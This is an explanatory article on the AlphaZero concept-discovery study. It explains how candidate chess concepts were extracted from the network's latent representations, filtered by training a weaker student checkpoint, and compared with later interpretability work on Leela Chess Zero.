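# Using a student network to select machine-discovered strategies that people can learn

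## What is a superhuman strategy, and why test it on a student network first?

Chess programs have played better than any person for decades. People learn from them mostly by asking about one position at a time. The program returns a best move and a score for the position, and the player has to work out the reason alone. Concept discovery is an attempt to find the reasons directly. Researchers look inside a program that plays better than people do, search for ideas people don't have, and try to put them into a form people can learn.

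One such attempt used AlphaZero, a system from the DeepMind laboratory that learned chess by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues described the work in a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), and published a revised version in the journal PNAS as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They extracted candidate ideas from AlphaZero, tested whether a weaker neural network could learn each one from examples, and taught some of the ideas that passed to four grandmasters, who afterwards found AlphaZero's moves more often than before. The unusual step was using a network in place of human students to filter the ideas before the grandmasters saw them.

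A superhuman strategy is a plan that works, that very good players tend not to look for, and that applies in more than one position. In one position from the study, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king. Most strong players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue the attack, and the grandmaster who studied the position chose that capture, according to the preprint. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 and starts regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and takes pressure off the black king, but by AlphaZero's analysis it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

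### How AlphaZero chooses a move

Earlier chess programs relied on human expertise. Programmers wrote rules of thumb for scoring a position and combined them with alpha-beta search, which works through possible continuations and discards those that cannot matter. All the strong chess programs before AlphaZero followed this design, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games. AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and random play. DeepMind's researchers reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) that it reached a superhuman level within 24 hours. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts the training run at about 44 million games and nine hours.

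The system has two parts, a neural network and a search. The network receives a list of numbers that encodes the current position, the preceding positions, and details such as castling rights. This list passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list, called the latent representation of the position at that layer. The network then outputs a policy, which gives every legal move a probability, and a value between −1 and 1, which estimates how the game will end.

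The search is called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It runs many short simulations from the current position, each following one sequence of moves and replies (a rollout) down a growing tree of possibilities. The policy steers the simulations towards promising moves, and the network's value estimates for the positions they reach affect which moves the next simulations try. As a result, more simulations follow the continuations that keep looking good. For the puzzles in the grandmaster study, the search ran up to 10,000 simulations per position (this number appears only in the preprint), and the researchers treated the most visited line as AlphaZero's main answer.

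The preprint compares this with how a person plays. A strong player assesses the position, thinks of a few candidate moves and calculates where each one leads. In AlphaZero, the policy supplies the candidates and the search does the calculating. Both parts determine the move, so Schut and colleagues wanted a method that draws on both.

AlphaZero trains its network on the results of its own searches and games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system plays itself and stores, for each position, the search's move probabilities and the game's eventual result. Training then adjusts the network so that its policy predicts those probabilities and its value predicts the result. The improved network generates the next batch of games. In the paper's set-up, training ran for a million steps, each using 4,096 stored positions,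 and a fresh copy of the network took over generating the games every 1,000 steps. As a result, the policy learns to immediately suggest moves that the search once needed many simulations to find.

Researchers can save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, at any point in training. Early checkpoints are weaker players. When McGrath and colleagues matched checkpoints against each other, the one from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the one from step 16,000. Their co-author Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, judged that the weaker checkpoint estimated the value of the pieces only crudely.

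Chess players express such differences in strength as Elo ratings. The gap between two ratings predicts the score, where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. FIDE, the international chess federation, uses tables for the conversion, and a formula in FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* comes close to them. If one player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected score per game is

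E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Schut and colleagues picked out interesting positions using two AlphaZero checkpoints 75 points apart. For that gap, 10^(−75/400) is about 0.65, so E is 1/1.65, or about 0.61. Over 100 games, the stronger player might win 40, draw 42 and lose 18. A footnote in their preprint gives 0.68 instead, but the formula gives that score only for a gap of about 131 points. The higher figure makes the stronger checkpoint's edge look larger than it was, though their method doesn't depend on it.

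### Knowledge and calculation

A rating measures how much stronger one player is than another, but it doesn't explain why. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of a machine's advantage: computing power, new ways of reasoning with knowledge that people already have, and knowledge that people lack. They set computing power aside and call the other two superhuman knowledge. This is a broad use of the term. Moving a queen from one wing to the other is not new, and the retreat to c1 counts as superhuman knowledge because of when AlphaZero plays it.

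The preprint then draws two overlapping circles. H stands for what humans know, including the abilities that rest on that knowledge, and M for the same in machines. The overlap, M∩H, holds what both have, such as the rough value of a rook. H−M holds what only humans have. One of the grandmasters quoted in the preprint gave what looks like an example. In a drawn position, AlphaZero forced the draw at once, where a person would have kept the game complicated and hoped for a mistake. M−H holds what only machines have, which the project set out to explore. The preprint's example comes from Go. In the second game of the match between AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move surprised both Lee and the commentators.

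The circles are only illustrative, because nobody has a list of everything that chess players know. Researchers have to estimate H from the positions that occur in human games, which show what people have played but not everything they understand.

The preprint leaves calculation out on the grounds that computing capacity "cannot be transferred". In one of its puzzles, AlphaZero moves its queen to a1, away from its own king, while Black prepares to attack that king. The move works because of a tactical resource a few moves later, a knight move to e6 followed by a bishop move to h3. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the resource hard to spot and said they would have worried about keeping the queens on the board at all. A player could memorise the advice to put the queen on a1 in such positions, but would lose games by following it without the calculation behind it.

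The line between knowledge and calculation is not sharp, though. According to the same passage of the preprint, heavy calculation may turn up ideas that people can then learn. AlphaZero's training is similar, since it teaches the network to predict the results of search without searching. Teaching a good move depends on whether it can be explained by a reason shorter than the calculation that found it.

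Schut and colleagues call such a reason a concept, which they define as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means that the information is useful for some task, and "unit" means that it is minimal, with everything irrelevant removed. In their example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can use it to pick out birds. They choose transfer from several possible ways to test the definition. If one agent can pass the concept to another, and the other then does better at a task, the concept was both useful and self-contained.

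Under this definition, a concept must therefore be teachable. A pattern inside AlphaZero that no second agent can use would not qualify, however regularly it appeared. The second agent can be "another AI agent or person", so a network that learns from AlphaZero counts just as much as a grandmaster does.

### What researchers had already found inside AlphaZero

People had already been learning from AlphaZero by reading its games. Players noticed, for instance, how readily it pushes the pawns at the edges of the board. Schut and colleagues object that people who read the games this way tend to find ideas that human chess vocabulary already covers.

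McGrath and colleagues had looked inside the network instead. They began with ideas that a programmer can write as a formula, such as whether a player still has both bishops, or how freely the pieces can move. Some of these came from the evaluation function of Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, and they wrote 116 more. For each idea, they ran up to 100,000 positions from human games through AlphaZero's network and fitted a linear function, called a probe, to predict the idea's value from the numbers in one layer. They then scored the probe on 30,000 positions that they had not used to fit it. A high score means that the layer carries the information in a form that is easy to extract.

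Many of the probes scored well, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Scores typically stayed low until about step 32,000 of training and then rose quickly. After about 128,000 steps, the relative piece values inferred from the network's value estimates settled near those that chess players commonly use. These results gave Schut and colleagues some reason to hope that an unfamiliar idea might also appear as a simple direction in the network's numbers.

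Probing could not show McGrath and colleagues where to find a superhuman strategy, because a person has to specify each idea beforehand, so a probe can only find ideas that people and the machine share. A good score also shows only that the information is present, not that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves. The scores mostly levelled off about halfway through the network, which McGrath and colleagues took to mean that the later layers were either selecting moves or computing features missing from their list of human ideas. They made a first attempt at finding patterns without human labels, but most of the patterns from the later layers remained unexplained. They end the paper by asking whether it is possible to go further and learn something new.

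### Too many candidates for four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues addressed that question by searching for directions that separate the lines AlphaZero chose from the lines it rejected. These directions have no human labels to show what they mean, or whether they mean anything. Schut and colleagues report that the search produces many candidates, and that some or many of them stand for ideas players already have or apply to only one chess position.

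Grandmasters are a poor choice for sorting the candidates because it would take too much of their time. In the preprint's study, each grandmaster spent two hours on a first set of puzzles, one hour with AlphaZero's answers, and two hours on a final set. Those five hours covered three or four concepts, so a thousand candidates would take between 1,250 and 1,700 hours of a grandmaster's time, nearly all of it wasted. The researchers report that selection with the student network removed 97.6% of the candidates and that a later novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100. The study had room for 13 concepts across all four players. If the researchers had drawn those 13 at random from the original pool, the expected number passing both tests would have been about 0.2, so the grandmasters would most likely have learned nothing that the researchers consider new and usable.

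A network is far more convenient to teach than a grandmaster. Researchers can easily teach it thousands of times, and the preprint reports that five passes through a concept's examples were enough to indicate how longer training would turn out. They can also start every lesson from the same saved checkpoint, so that what the network learned from one concept doesn't affect the test of the next, whereas a grandmaster can't unlearn earlier lessons. And they can train an identical copy on unrelated positions to see how much of the improvement comes from the concept rather than from chess training in general.

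Using a student network also lets the researchers rule out deeper calculation as a way to pass the test. The student chooses its move from the policy alone, without any search, so whatever it gains from the lesson must be stored in the network itself.

Testing strategies on a student network saves effort only if what the network can learn helps predict what a person can learn. The student is an earlier version of the teacher, AlphaZero, with the same layers, the same way of encoding the board and the same history of self-play up to the point where the researchers saved it. It learns through a training procedure that adjusts its weights to bring its move probabilities closer to AlphaZero's. A grandmaster instead studies a handful of positions with some analysis, drawing on a lifetime of human games and advice. The preprint acknowledges that teaching an AI agent "may be inherently different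 from teaching humans". If it is, the filter could pass ideas that no person can absorb, or reject ideas that a person would have grasped easily.

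## How are candidate concepts extracted from AlphaZero?

Schut and colleagues represent each candidate as a concept vector, a direction in the network's latent representation. A position's score for the concept is the dot product of the concept vector and the position's latent representation (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). They look for a vector that gives the line AlphaZero chose higher scores than the lines it rejected.

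### Finding positions worth studying

In most chess positions, the best move follows from something players already know, such as recapturing a piece. To find less ordinary positions, the researchers compared the final AlphaZero with a version 75 Elo points weaker. They kept the positions from AlphaZero's own games where the two policies preferred different moves. According to the preprint, there were 3,974 such positions from 1,308 games, or about three per game. The main text of the PNAS version doesn't include these counts.

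Any difference between the two versions is probably something the network learned late in training, and the researchers expected ideas from this stage to be complex. They test for novelty separately and don't claim that such ideas are therefore new to people.

Disagreement between the two networks is a rough signal. Two moves can be so close in quality that a slight change in the weights reverses their ranking, and sometimes the stronger network is the one that is wrong. The next step removes many of the near-ties.

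### Chosen and rejected lines

For each position, the researchers run AlphaZero's tree search and take the line it prefers. They pair this line with inferior ones from the same search tree, which have a lower value estimate or fewer visits. The preprint requires a value at least 0.20 lower, a visit count at least 10% lower, or both. On AlphaZero's scale from −1 to 1, a gap of 0.20 amounts to about one extra point over ten games.

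These thresholds are meant to exclude pairs of lines where AlphaZero's choice is arbitrary, because a vector fitted to such a choice would not represent a concept. Schut and colleagues describe three cases. In active planning, the chosen line increases something desirable, such as the activity of the pieces. In prophylactic (preventive) planning, it avoids something undesirable, such as the loss of a piece. In the third case, the two lines are about equally good, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

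One rejected line leaves many possible explanations open, so the researchers also collect rejected lines that branch off later, after AlphaZero has played one or more moves of its plan. The preprint follows lines to a depth of 5 or 10, and the PNAS version places the last branching point five steps before the end to leave enough play to compare. A line of depth 10 can therefore have rejected alternatives starting at six points, while a line of depth 5 can have them only at the starting position.

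The method can look for two kinds of concept. A static concept, such as having both bishops, is visible in a single position. A dynamic concept becomes visible only over a sequence of positions. For instance, the queen's retreat to c1 makes little sense until the other pieces have followed it across the board. Schut and colleagues use static concepts only to check the method on ideas that people have already labelled, and they search for new ideas only among dynamic concepts.

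### The optimisation problem

Write z⁺(t) for the latent representation at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻(t, j) for the latent representation at step t of the rejected line that branches off at step j. The problem is then to find the vector v that does the following:

minimise ‖v‖₁

subject to v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t, j) for every step t ≤ T and every branching point j ≤ T − 5.

Here T is the depth of the line, and ‖v‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. If a concept matters only to the side whose plan it is, the researchers used every second step. The problem is convex, so any solution that small changes cannot improve is also the best overall. The researchers solved it with cvxpy, a Python library for such problems.

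For preventive plans, the inequality is reversed. If v solves the active version of a problem for two lines, then −v solves the preventive version for the same lines, because flipping the sign doesn't change the L1 norm. The calculation therefore doesn't show whether AlphaZero was pursuing one thing or avoiding its opposite, so a person has to judge that from the positions.

The problem as printed also has a trivial solution, in which every entry of v is zero. Every position then scores zero, so all the constraints hold because 0 ≥ 0, and the L1 norm is at its minimum of zero. A solver given exactly this problem would always return the zero vector, which cannot distinguish one position from another.

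The usual remedy is to require the chosen line to score higher by a margin of at least some fixed amount, such as 1. Neither the preprint nor the equations in the PNAS version include a margin or a normalisation that fixes the size of v. The PNAS version writes the constraint for static concepts as v·z ≥ 0, which the zero vector also satisfies. The researchers did obtain usable vectors, so their code presumably contained something that is missing from the equations. Outsiders can't check, because AlphaZero's code is proprietary.

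If the missing piece was a single margin for all constraints, its size would not matter. Raising the margin from 1 to 10 would multiply every entry of the solution by 10 without changing its direction, so the same lines would still score higher than the same alternatives. The omission would then be only a nuisance for anyone reproducing the work.

A small example shows what the L1 norm does. Suppose that the latent representation has only three entries and that there are two steps to compare. Subtract the rejected line's representation from the chosen line's at each step, and suppose that the differences are (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1). With a margin of 1, the constraints are

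2v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1

2v₁ + v₃ ≥ 1.

The solution is (0.5, 0, 0), with an L1 norm of 0.5. Raising v₁ by 1 adds 2 to the left side of both constraints, while raising v₂ or v₃ by 1 adds 1 to only one of them. The vector (0, 1, 1) also satisfies both constraints, but its norm is 2. So the solver gives a nonzero value only to the entry that differs strongly at both steps and sets the entries that differ at only one step to zero.

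Minimising the sum of squares instead would give (4/9, 1/9, 1/9). Small entries add very little to the total once squared, so the minimum spreads some weight over all three. In the L1 norm, each unit of weight adds the same amount however small the entry, so an entry is exactly zero if using it would raise the total. Schut and colleagues rely on this to make each concept minimal, as their definition requires.

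The real problem is much less constrained than the example. Layer 19 of AlphaZero's network has 16,384 entries, while a line of depth 10 with six rejected alternatives gives at most 60 inequalities. Some vector will therefore nearly always fit, even if no single idea guided AlphaZero's choice of moves, so finding one is very weak evidence of a concept. The later branching points help a little by ruling out some accidental solutions, but a vector that fits one position may still be useless in every other position.

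### Which layers to search

Each layer of AlphaZero's network computes its own latent representation. Schut and colleagues focused on the final layers, which tend to hold more complex concepts and are more likely to affect the choice of move. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and compared the representations in those layers.

For each layer and each set of games, the researchers computed the rank of the latent representations, which is the number of independent directions those representations span. The researchers treat the rank informally as a proxy for the number of concepts. They used 17,184 positions, slightly more than the number of entries in the largest layer, so that the sample size would not limit the rank.

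| Layer | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

The researchers chose layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, and layer 23, which belongs to the policy. AlphaZero's games have about 5% more independent directions than human games in layer 19, and about 3% more in layer 23. At the input, human games have very slightly more. The researchers conclude that the extra directions in AlphaZero's games don't simply come from more varied positions.

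The comparison is a reasonable way to choose a layer, but it is weak evidence for superhuman concepts. A direction adds to the rank even if it records a detail that is irrelevant to the game's outcome. Two sets of positions can also have the same rank at the input but contain different combinations of pieces, which the network might turn into extra directions in later layers.

### Testing the method on known ideas

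Concepts that no person has discovered have no human labels to check against, so Schut and colleagues first tested the method on concepts that do. They fitted a vector for each concept on some of the labelled data and measured how often it satisfied the constraints on the rest. These figures come from the preprint because the main text of the PNAS version says only that the method found high-quality vectors from little data.

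In layer 19, the vectors for chess pieces satisfied 99% of the held-out constraints. Vectors for themes from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of positions sorted by strategic idea, satisfied 92%, and vectors for concepts from Stockfish's evaluation function satisfied 76%. If each constraint compares a position that has the concept with one that lacks it, a random vector would satisfy about half of them. The Stockfish result would then be roughly halfway between chance and a perfect score, even though human labels identified which positions had the concept.

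The preprint is inconsistent about the split between fitting and testing data, which is 80/20 in the main text and 90/10 in the appendix. The average score is 0.92, and every theme in the Strategic Test Suite scores between 0.9 and 1.0, so the method didn't fail on any of those themes.

The method also needed fewer examples than the earlier probes of AlphaZero's network. This matters because researchers searching for a new concept have no large set of positions known to share it. They have only one position, one chosen line and a handful of rejected ones, so they could not use a method that needed thousands of examples.

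As with the earlier probes, high scores don't prove that the network uses the information. The preprint therefore adds an amplification test, which strengthens a concept in AlphaZero's latent representation. If AlphaZero relies on the concept, this should change which moves it chooses. This test is more demanding than checking whether a vector sorts positions correctly. But the main text of the PNAS version omits it, and mentions the difficulty of establishing causal links with a model's predictions as a known limitation of concept-based explanations. The published article's main evidence that the new vectors are useful comes from teaching them to the student network.

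Schut and colleagues also connect the vectors for known ideas to the newly discovered ones in a graph. The weight of a link depends on how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. One discovered concept, for example, is linked to White's space (the area White controls) and to recapturing. The researchers suggest that the link to recapturing exists because the plan wins material back a few moves later. These links help a person start working out what a vector means, but space and recapturing are such common themes in chess that they narrow it down very little.

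### What the method takes for granted

Scoring positions with a dot product works only if the network represents the concept linearly, as a weighted sum of the entries in a layer. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption. They defend it by pointing out that linear methods have extracted a wide range of concepts from neural networks, and they accept that they will miss concepts the network represents in other ways.

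A concept vector could miss the idea of opposite-coloured bishops. In endgames where each side has one bishop, whether the two bishops move on squares of different colours can decide if the game is a draw. Suppose that one entry in a layer is 1 when White's bishop is on light squares and −1 when it is on dark squares, and that another entry does the same for Black's bishop. The bishops are on opposite colours when the entries are 1 and −1, in either order. No weighted sum of the two entries is higher in both of these cases than in both of the others. A concept vector could therefore detect the idea only if the network had already computed it and stored the result as an extra entry.

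Minimising the L1 norm adds the assumption that a concept involves few entries of the latent representation. That makes sense if individual entries have clear meanings, but if each entry contributes to many unrelated ideas, a vector built from a few of them will mix parts of all those ideas. Schut and colleagues say they use several rejected lines partly to make such mixed vectors less likely.

The method also looks for a single concept behind each plan. The researchers' definition allows a plan to serve several concepts at once, and strong chess moves often do. A queen retreat might protect a pawn, clear a path for a rook and prepare an attack on the other side. The optimisation would then return the direction that separates the lines with the lowest objective value, which could represent one of the three reasons or a blend of them. They list this as a limitation and suggest studying how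 the concepts in a plan relate to each other.

The method also requires the chosen line to score at least as high on the concept as the rejected one at every step. Many plans don't produce an advantage at every step. In a sacrifice, a player gives up material for several moves before getting anything back, so any concept that tracks material would fail the early constraints and pass the late ones. The method can still find a vector for the sacrifice, but the vector has to represent something that holds throughout, such as the exposure of the enemy king.

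### Later work on chess networks

Since the preprint appeared, researchers have tried other ways of extracting concepts, mostly on Leela Chess Zero, a program modelled on AlphaZero. Leela is open source, so anyone can inspect it.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) builds on Schut and colleagues' dynamic concepts and also studies the network together with the tree search. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each latent representation as a combination of a few of them. The contrastive version favours directions that differ between latent representations, and the paper adds automated checks that the dictionary is relevant. Schut and colleagues solve a separate problem for each concept vector, but here one dictionary has to serve many positions, so a direction that fits a single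 position by accident is less likely to be kept.

A dictionary also lets researchers find several concepts in one decision. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) takes this much further, using a version of Leela that plays at grandmaster level without search. The network is a transformer, the type behind most language models, and it processes the board as 64 separate squares. The researchers replaced its internal components with sparse approximations in which only a few features are active on any square. They trained these replacements on 800 million squares, or 12.5 million full boards, from games on the website Lichess.

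Lin and colleagues then checked what some features meant by writing a rule for each one. For a feature that seems to detect the opponent's knight, the rule is that it should be active on squares where the opponent has a knight. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule on which the feature is active. The knight feature scored 100% on both. A feature for threats of immediate checkmate by the opponent's queen had a precision of 67% and a recall of 10%. They attribute the low recall of some features to the rules being too broad, because several features can each detect part of what one rule describes.

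Three chess players also rated how consistent the features were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Features from the two types of replacement averaged 4.15 and 3.73, while the network's original neurons averaged 2.05. In Leela at least, the original entries don't seem to be the easiest units to interpret, which weakens the case for a method that looks for concepts using as few of them as possible. But there were only three raters, and the finding may not carry over to AlphaZero, which is a different kind of network.

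To test whether the features affect play, Lin and colleagues remove them one at a time and measure how the probability of a move changes. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. Leela gives this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture on g7. The researchers trace the evaluation of the checkmate to information about White's bishop on d3 and the black rook defending from f7. They trace Leela's failure to rank the checkmate first to features that overweight defensive concerns around the pawn on g2. A single vector for this decision would have had to omit most of this information.

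A plan of ten moves probably involves more considerations than the single move in that example. But a player doesn't necessarily need to learn every part of a network's evaluation of a move. Schut and colleagues want to teach concepts from a few puzzles, and one direction that groups similar positions is easier to use for this than a map of dozens of features.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) studies how much of a plan a network works out before any search begins, using a version of Leela with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It uses activation patching, which means running the network on a position and on an altered copy, then moving internal activations from one run into the other to see which affect the chosen move. Jenner and colleagues had earlier found evidence of learned look-ahead in chess networks. If AlphaZero's network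 also looks ahead in this way, part of a dynamic concept may already be present in the latent representation of the starting position, and the line between static and dynamic concepts is less clear than the method assumes.

It is also uncertain how well concepts from standard chess generalise. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that Schut and colleagues analysed only standard chess positions. The paper examines a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays standard chess at a rating of 2750 but falls closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Much of that network's skill evidently depends on familiar piece arrangements. AlphaZero might do better, because it learned through self-play, whereas the transformer learned chess as a sequence-prediction problem. But a concept vector that works in thousands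 of standard positions could still depend on the structures that standard openings produce.

None of these methods solves the problem of recognising a new idea. Lin and colleagues verify features using rules drawn from existing chess vocabulary, so a feature that fits no rule might be either an idea no player has had or noise.

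## How does the student network decide which concepts are kept?

A vector that separates AlphaZero's chosen line from the rejected ones may represent a real idea or may fit one position by accident. To test which, Schut and colleagues collect positions that fit the vector, train a weaker student network on some of them using AlphaZero's move probabilities, and check whether it then plays more like AlphaZero in the rest. Concepts that pass go through a second filter, which compares them with human games.

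### Collecting prototypes

Each vector comes from a single position, so the researchers first need other positions where it applies. They run AlphaZero's tree search on many positions and take the chosen line and one inferior line from each. A position counts as a prototype of the concept if the chosen line scores at least as high as the inferior one at every step:

v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) for every step t ≤ T.

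This is the same inequality that produced the vector, except that v is now fixed and the position varies.

A meaningless vector also has prototypes, so finding them is not evidence that a concept is real. Suppose that v is random and that each step has a 50% chance of passing. With lines of depth 5, one position in 32 would pass, or about 940 out of 30,000. With lines of depth 10, about 30 would pass. The true numbers would probably be higher, because consecutive positions share most of their pieces and the steps therefore aren't independent. This makes the control with random vectors in the preprint's appendix important. In the PNAS version, the researchers say that teaching with a random vector "would lead to no improvement".

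For static concepts, the preprint uses the top 2.5% of 30,000 positions, or 750, as prototypes. It gives no number for dynamic concepts, the kind the grandmasters studied, and the PNAS version mentions only "a small set". Even if the dynamic sets were several times smaller, the student would still have had far more material than a grandmaster, who learned each concept from four puzzles.

The researchers then divide the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set.

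### Choosing a student that doesn't know the concept

If a student already plays AlphaZero's moves, a good test score doesn't show that it learned anything from the lesson. A complete beginner would be no better, because a set of positions on one theme can't teach the whole game. The researchers look for something in between among AlphaZero's own checkpoints. For each checkpoint, they calculate how often it prefers the same move as the final AlphaZero:

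agreement = (1/N) Σ 1[argmax π_s(x) = argmax π_t(x)].

The sum runs over the N positions x in the test set. The student's and teacher's policies are π_s and π_t, and argmax picks the move with the highest probability. The bracket equals 1 if the two moves match and 0 otherwise. Schut and colleagues call the result the policy overlap, also known as top-1 agreement.

The student is the latest checkpoint whose agreement with AlphaZero is below 0.2, meaning that it misses AlphaZero's preferred move in more than four out of five prototypes. It should be the strongest available player that meets this limit. The paper gives no reason for setting the limit at 0.2.

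In the PNAS version's results, the student is the checkpoint from 16,000 training iterations, which is very early. McGrath and colleagues' checkpoint from the same step lost every game to the checkpoint from step 32,000. According to their account, quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, AlphaZero first discovers the value of the pieces, then acquires basic opening knowledge in a short period, and then refines its openings over hundreds of thousands of further steps. If the two projects counted training the same way, the student was still learning roughly how much each piece is worth.

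The candidate concepts come from positions where AlphaZero disagrees with a version only 75 Elo points weaker. The student is presumably far weaker than either, so it lacks much more than the concept. When it gets better at the prototype positions, some of the improvement could come from ordinary chess knowledge that the weaker version already had.

### Training the student to match AlphaZero

The training procedure adjusts the student's weights to minimise

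loss = Σ KL(π_t(x), π_s(x)),

where the sum runs over the training prototypes. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If AlphaZero gives move a the probability p(a) and the student gives it q(a), then

KL(p, q) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)),

summed over the legal moves. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Each term is weighted by AlphaZero's probability for the move, so the student pays most for neglecting a move that AlphaZero favours.

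Here is an example with invented numbers. A position has three legal moves, to which AlphaZero gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The student starts with 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The divergence is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.58.

After some training, the student's probabilities are 0.38, 0.40 and 0.22, and the divergence has fallen to 0.21. The student still prefers the second move, so the position counts as a miss under top-1 agreement. With more training, the probabilities become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.09, and the student prefers AlphaZero's move. The student can therefore get much closer to AlphaZero's probabilities before top-1 agreement changes.

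Both formulas use AlphaZero's policy without the search as the teacher, but the concept vectors come from lines that the search preferred. In positions where the search overrules the policy, the student would be learning a move that AlphaZero wouldn't play. The test also covers only the move in the prototype itself, so a student could score a point by finding the queen's retreat to c1 even if it couldn't find the regrouping that follows.

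An epoch is one pass through the training prototypes. The PNAS version reports results after 50 epochs. The five-epoch runs in the preprint's appendix were probably meant to screen many candidates quickly. If a concept had 600 training prototypes, the student network would process 3,000 positions in five epochs and 30,000 in 50, counting repeats.

### Separating the concept from general improvement

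A weak student will probably get better at chess whichever positions AlphaZero labels for it. To measure this general improvement, Schut and colleagues train a second copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, restricted to positions with meaningful plans. They prefer AlphaZero's games to human ones because the play is better and the positions are closer to those in the student's earlier training. A student trained on unfamiliar kinds of positions might do badly for that reason alone.

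They then test both copies on held-out prototypes and on random positions, which gives four results for each concept. The table illustrates this for one concept, and all its numbers are invented. The example has 750 prototypes, 600 for training and 150 for testing, and 150 random positions for testing.

| | Agreement on concept prototypes | Agreement on random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18% | 30% |
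| After training on the concept | 46% | 36% |
| After training on random positions | 26% | 34% |

The student trained on the concept gains 28 percentage points on the prototypes. The student trained on random positions gains 8 points on the same prototypes, so only 20 of the 28 points depend on the choice of training material. When both students are tested on random positions, training on the concept is better by only 2 points, well within the margin of error for 150 positions. Subtracting those 2 points from the 20 leaves a concept-specific gain of 18.

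The last subtraction removes any advantage that also appears on random positions. Suppose the student trained on the concept had reached 54% on random positions instead of 36%, with everything else unchanged. The concept lesson would then be better by 20 points on both tests, and the concept-specific gain would be zero. The prototypes would just be better material for learning chess in general, perhaps because they contain clearer plans than random positions.

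The control also guards against a problem in how the researchers choose the student. According to the formula, they use the same test set to select a checkpoint and to measure what it learns. A checkpoint could score below 0.2 by chance on those positions, and its score might then recover after any kind of training. Both copies start from the same checkpoint and are tested on the same positions, so such a recovery should raise both scores.

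The actual results partly match both versions of the example. In the PNAS version, students trained on a concept improved significantly more than students trained on random positions, both on random positions and on prototypes. Concept prototypes were therefore better training material in general. According to the preprint, students trained on a concept also gained less on random positions than on concept positions. This supports a concept-specific effect, but the statement doesn't appear in the main text of the PNAS version. A full check would subtract the gains for each concept, as in the example.

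### How efficient was the lesson?

Schut and colleagues also report that after training for 50 epochs on a concept's prototypes, the student reached a level on that concept that would have taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 iterations of self-play. If each iteration used 4,096 positions, as in McGrath and colleagues' set-up, even 10,000 iterations would use about 41 million positions.

The comparison overstates how efficiently the student learns. During self-play, AlphaZero has to discover good moves and improves at every kind of position, whereas the student is given the trained AlphaZero's move probabilities and scored on only one kind. Still, the result shows that a network can learn the relevant moves from a small set of examples, which was not obvious beforehand. If a concept had needed millions of examples, there would have been little reason to try teaching it to people with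 a handful of puzzles.

### What else could produce a concept-specific gain?

The student might learn to handle a type of position without learning the idea that AlphaZero uses in it. Suppose most of a concept's prototypes are rook endgames. A student with almost no chess skill would learn basic endgame technique, such as putting its rook behind a passed pawn (a pawn that no enemy pawn can stop). It would then improve much more on the held-out prototypes, which are also mostly rook endgames, than on random positions. All four results would match those expected for a real concept, even though club players already know the technique.

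A stricter control would use positions that have similar pieces and pawn structures but don't satisfy the concept's inequalities. If the student improved more on the prototypes than on these matched positions, the gain would be harder to attribute to endgame technique. Random positions can't provide this comparison because they contain few rook endgames, and random vectors can't because their prototypes needn't resemble each other.

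Near-duplicates could also inflate the gain. Schut and colleagues held back the test positions and point out that the student therefore could not have memorised them. But two positions a move or two apart in the same game can be almost identical and have the same best plan. If the researchers assigned positions individually to the training and test sets, the training set could contain near-copies of test positions. The student trained on random positions would rarely see such near-copies, so their effect would look like concept-specific learning. Assigning whole games to one set or the other would avoid this problem. In the main text, they say only that the allocation was random.

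The appendix to the preprint describes a further check on whether students had only memorised positions or had become slightly better at everything. The researchers tested students on concepts other than the one they had been taught, and found that they improved more on related concepts than on unrelated ones. Memorisation or general improvement alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

But related concepts tend to occur in similar positions, so a student that had learned some rook endgame technique would also do better on other concepts that involve rook endgames. So although the check is good evidence that what the student learns carries over to other positions, it doesn't show that the student learned the particular idea behind AlphaZero's choice.

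### What does the 97.6% rejection rate measure?

Schut and colleagues attribute the 97.6% rejection rate to using the latest checkpoint with agreement below 0.2 as the student.

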